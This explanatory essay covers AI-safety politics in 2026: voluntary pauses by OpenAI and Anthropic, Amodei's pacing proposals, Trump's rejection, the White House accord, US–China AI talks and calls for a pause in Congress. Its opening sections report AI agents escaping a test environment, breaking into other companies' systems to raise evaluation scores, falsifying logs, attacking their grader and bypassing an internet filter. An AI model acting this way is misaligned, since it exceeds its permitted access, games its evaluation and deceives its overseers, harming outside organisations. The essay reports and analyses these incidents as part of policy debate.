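A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents escaped a locked testing environment and broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to raise their scores on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent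 had breached a government health data portal.

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports three of METR's findings. The agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program grading them.

Sam Altman, who had been a leading supporter of faster development, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

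### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause only a few months earlier. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company writes for itself, that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This applies the race argument to a company, whose competitor could be American or Chinese.

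That summer's accidents led both Anthropic and OpenAI to stop some work anyway. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In August the company announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

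Some of Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. Anthropic then stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when confident in its additional safeguards.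 It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

These pauses count against the simplest form of the race argument, because two leading American developers stopped important work without waiting for China, Congress or each other. But the August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of the companies' work. Each company also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, so outsiders had little way of knowing whether a pause had fixed anything. The September incident suggests that the first pause had not fixed enough.

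### Amodei's plan and its China condition

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a more organised proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. First, AI systems had begun to accelerate the development of their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

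His forecast extrapolates from the July attack. The attack is good evidence that current agents can cooperate in harmful ways nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that developers will fail to correct the problem before they build much stronger agents.

Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models then could not deceive people or carry out attacks well enough for researchers to learn much from them. Current models can do so, and he now believes that spending an extra year or two on making models safer could greatly reduce the danger. He calls this "pacing" rather than a halt because companies would keep training models but take longer to test and correct them.

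He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Some banking regulators similarly place supervisors inside banks. The second step needs government help because antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on how fast they improve their products. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,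 also supported the plan.

Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, beginning with a ban on AI help for biological weapons. The next would be compulsory testing of powerful models before release, followed by a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The last would be a full pause, which he considers unlikely because governments could hardly verify it.

Unlike the July signers, Amodei put the rivalry with China at the centre of his proposal. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that his most important condition is that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A six-month lead would allow a slowdown of at most six months, and if a Chinese company caught up, democracies could not slow down at all, however dangerous the models had become. Amodei therefore wants tighter chip controls,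 better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. He thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits with Beijing later.

That timetable fits badly with Amodei's own warning. If a catastrophic botnet is possible within a year, negotiations that become easier in three to five years will not prevent it. He could reply that the first two steps are meant for the near term and don't depend on Beijing. But the first lets outsiders see a dangerous project, not stop it, and the second can go only as far as the present American lead allows.

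Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never explains what a Chinese "lead" would consist of, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination without the factories, minerals and trained soldiers that drones also require. He also finds a contradiction. When Amodei discusses safety, he fears that AI will escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes the same systems will obey Beijing. The contradiction is only partial, because Amodei did mention that Chinese projects could lose control too, but it is still fair to ask why an uncontrollable technology would be so valuable.

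A columnist in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and extend its lead at the same time. The columnist applies a game-theory preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which describes a leader that pauses while the country behind sprints to overtake it. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and a single sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

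### Amodei's second essay

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would require developers to assess risks and accept tests, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and let the government influence the pace of frontier development more generally. By then Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

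Some people who fear AI more than Amodei does think his plan is much too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence, even if it also encourages them to copy its safety practices. He thinks those practices are still far from adequate, so spreading them doesn't make up for encouraging the race.

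### Why Trump refused

Donald Trump rejected the proposal within three days. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them. On a visit to Ireland, he repeated his slogan that whoever wins AI, wins. On 26 September, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman had suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement.

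The administration's main reason is China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". Trump also believes regulation could destroy much of AI's potential. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that required care, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

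His suspicion of the companies' motives has some basis. The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it might benefit from rules that only rich companies could afford to follow. But commercial advantage can't be the whole explanation, because an evaluator with an office inside Anthropic might find something that would reduce the value of those shares.

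The best argument for Trump's position is that companies had already paused when they saw danger, so a compulsory slowdown might add little safety while risking the American lead. It would also leave China free to continue. Critics reply that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and that its commercial interest in doing so grows with every week of waiting. The administration had not left developers entirely alone, either. Fortune pointed out in July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency.

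Some experts doubt for other reasons that a slowdown is possible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, discussing an earlier Anthropic report, describes the company's idea as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic acknowledged that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. A treaty therefore seems unlikely soon, though the difficulty is hardly a reason to avoid discussing one.

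### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration offered companies a voluntary alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the signers as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

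The one-page document has no legal force, though Trump described it as "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signers promised four layers of oversight, and on 3 December they met administration officials to set dates for them. The table combines the September promises with the dates in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December |
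|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Let an outside evaluator assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
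| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive both sets of reports | Aim to hold a first meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The controls respond directly to the events of the summer. Companies promised to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as expected from a government concerned with enemies, but they also promised to stop their models from entering systems in unintended ways. The second promise would cover an agent that attacks another company to improve its test score, even though the agent has no connection with China.

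But none of the four layers limits the speed of development. The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither sets up a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass an audit after very different examinations. The signers agreed to develop common standards over time, and the text leaves open the possibility of making them law. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point.

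Amodei thinks the accord advocates steps similar to his own embedded evaluators. They are somewhat similar, but an auditor who visits to assess a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works there every day. The accord's usefulness will depend heavily on what the companies let their auditors see and whether the public learns what the auditors found. None of the dates set in December concerns publication.

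### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They apparently did not discuss who decides to use nuclear weapons, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*. Joe Biden and Xi discussed that question when they met in Peru in November. Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* quotes the White House statement, in which the two leaders affirmed the need for humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's summary repeated the point. The statement did not provide for inspections or commit anyone to further meetings.

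The two governments returned to AI in 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that in the talks before the September summit, Bessent concentrated on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Few observers expected much more. A CNN analysis summarised in Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία* noted that Chinese diplomats usually settle results long before leaders meet, and that Trump had already rejected global controls on AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thought the governments should at least begin to discuss loss of control and how to moderate the pace of development.

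After the September summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for defusing serious incidents. According to InfoCom, the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to reveal. According to the American account, Trump and Xi also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", and the official name of the talks is the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. In its statement, China called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

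VOA asked several specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely reason to use it would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first need its own system for making companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would treat accidents during research separately from deliberate attacks, and would want the leaders told quickly if an incident affected the control of nuclear weapons.

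Triolo's first condition is a serious obstacle because Washington can't warn Beijing about an attack that an American company hasn't disclosed. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report such incidents, and China has only announced plans for one.

### Spoken promises in Shenzhen

The White House had said the next exchange under the dialogue would take place by November. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

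It is unclear whether the dialogue then took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but there seems to be no public record of a separate session, its participants or an exchange of testing methods. Officials may have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen talks that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The agreement is hard to confirm because no written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's remark is compatible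 with Bessent's account but does not mention the military.

Even Bessent's wording leaves a large gap, since a rule about "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing its target, but a rule about "major" actions might not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits, wartime commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still approve each attack, but might exercise little independent judgment.

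| Understanding | Best available record |
|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Published by both governments |
| Regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Announced by both governments, under different names |
| Channel for serious AI incidents (September 2026) | White House announcement, without a starting date |
| Exchange of methods for testing models (November 2026) | Bessent's speech before the summit |
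| Humans take part in military decisions made with AI (November 2026) | Bessent's interview; a more general remark by Xi |

Trump has described the talks more modestly than Bessent has. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of that summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thinks the dialogue can help build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

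### Why Beijing is suspicious

Xi raised with Trump the possibility that AI could escape human control, and Chinese officials have called for stronger safeguards. But the Chinese government has not publicly offered to slow development, and state media treated Amodei's proposal as a plan to hold China back. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, which described the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

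Much of this suspicion comes from Anthropic's public writing. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei then asked for a slowdown no larger than the American lead, and for chip controls to extend that lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China would remain behind for as long as the arrangement lasted.

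The suspicion extends beyond officials. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. He also expects AI to overtake him at his job within a year. He carries on because, if he slowed down, other companies would develop the same models and end his career anyway, a reason an American engineer could also give.

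Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed in detail Anthropic's earlier warning about self-improving AI. They explained that AI could start to improve faster than governments could respond, and observed that the company's call for a pause had been received less warmly than it had hoped. So Chinese experts can discuss the danger without accepting the pause that Anthropic called for.

The first two levels of Amodei's proposal would probably be the easiest to separate from the rivalry between the United States and China. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would protect both countries without much changing their relative power. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to *The Straits Times*, suggests talking about vulnerabilities that both countries recognise, since a government is unlikely to be comfortable negotiating with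 people who call it a "grave danger". But changing the language alone won't be enough, because Beijing has a material reason to distrust the United States as long as it offers restraint while tightening limits on China's chip supply.

### Calls for a pause in Congress

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, went much further than the companies. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. Wang, who had once paid for a newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI War", urged researchers to leave the "default path". Ansari shared the essay and said Congress must urgently "pause advanced AI development" and ban artificial superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027.

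The midterm elections of 3 November could not turn Ansari's statement into law. Trump can veto a bill until his term ends in January 2029, whichever party controls each chamber of the new Congress that takes office in January 2027. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both the House and the Senate, so many Republicans would have to vote for a measure that their president had described as giving up the race.

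Amodei's November principles are less demanding and might attract more legislators. The risk assessments and outside audits resemble what companies promised in the accord, so a bill containing them would mainly make voluntary duties compulsory. The speed limits would be much harder to pass, because legislators who vote for them would have to explain what happens if China doesn't adopt them. Thezvi notes that Amodei also opposes broad federal pre-emption, so his approach would let states keep stricter rules.

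### Which commitments have faced a test?

Anthropic's pledge to pause is the clearest failure, because the company withdrew it when keeping it would have put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The pledge had been in writing for years, but only Anthropic could enforce it.

OpenAI stopped valuable work twice and gave up a planned release while it was competing with Anthropic for customers and Trump was calling for speed. This is evidence that a frontier developer will slow down despite commercial pressure, at least when its own agents have just caused an embarrassing accident. A pause in response to a warning, before any accident, would be stronger evidence.

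Anthropic has so far kept its promise to admit evaluators, who had started work by November. Keeping it will be harder when they want to report something that could delay a profitable model. Nvidia sent representatives in December even though Huang, who had signed the accord for the company, had resigned in November, which is a small sign that the accord is holding. The accord's first deadlines fall on 31 December, but how the companies respond to an auditor's first serious criticism will reveal more than whether they hire auditors on time.

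Of the commitments between the two governments, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has the best record. Neither government is known to have renounced it, and Bessent's account of Shenzhen suggests that it survived the change of American president. But the promise is easy to keep, because no leader has much reason to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. The understanding about other military decisions would slow both armies in battle, and without an agreed text neither side could prove that the other had broken it.

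As far as is publicly known, the incident channel has not been tested. Triolo thinks it could remain useful in a crisis if both countries protect the sensitive information they exchange through it. The first government to use it in a real incident would have to admit to a rival that one of its own companies had lost control of an AI system, and the rival might exploit that admission.
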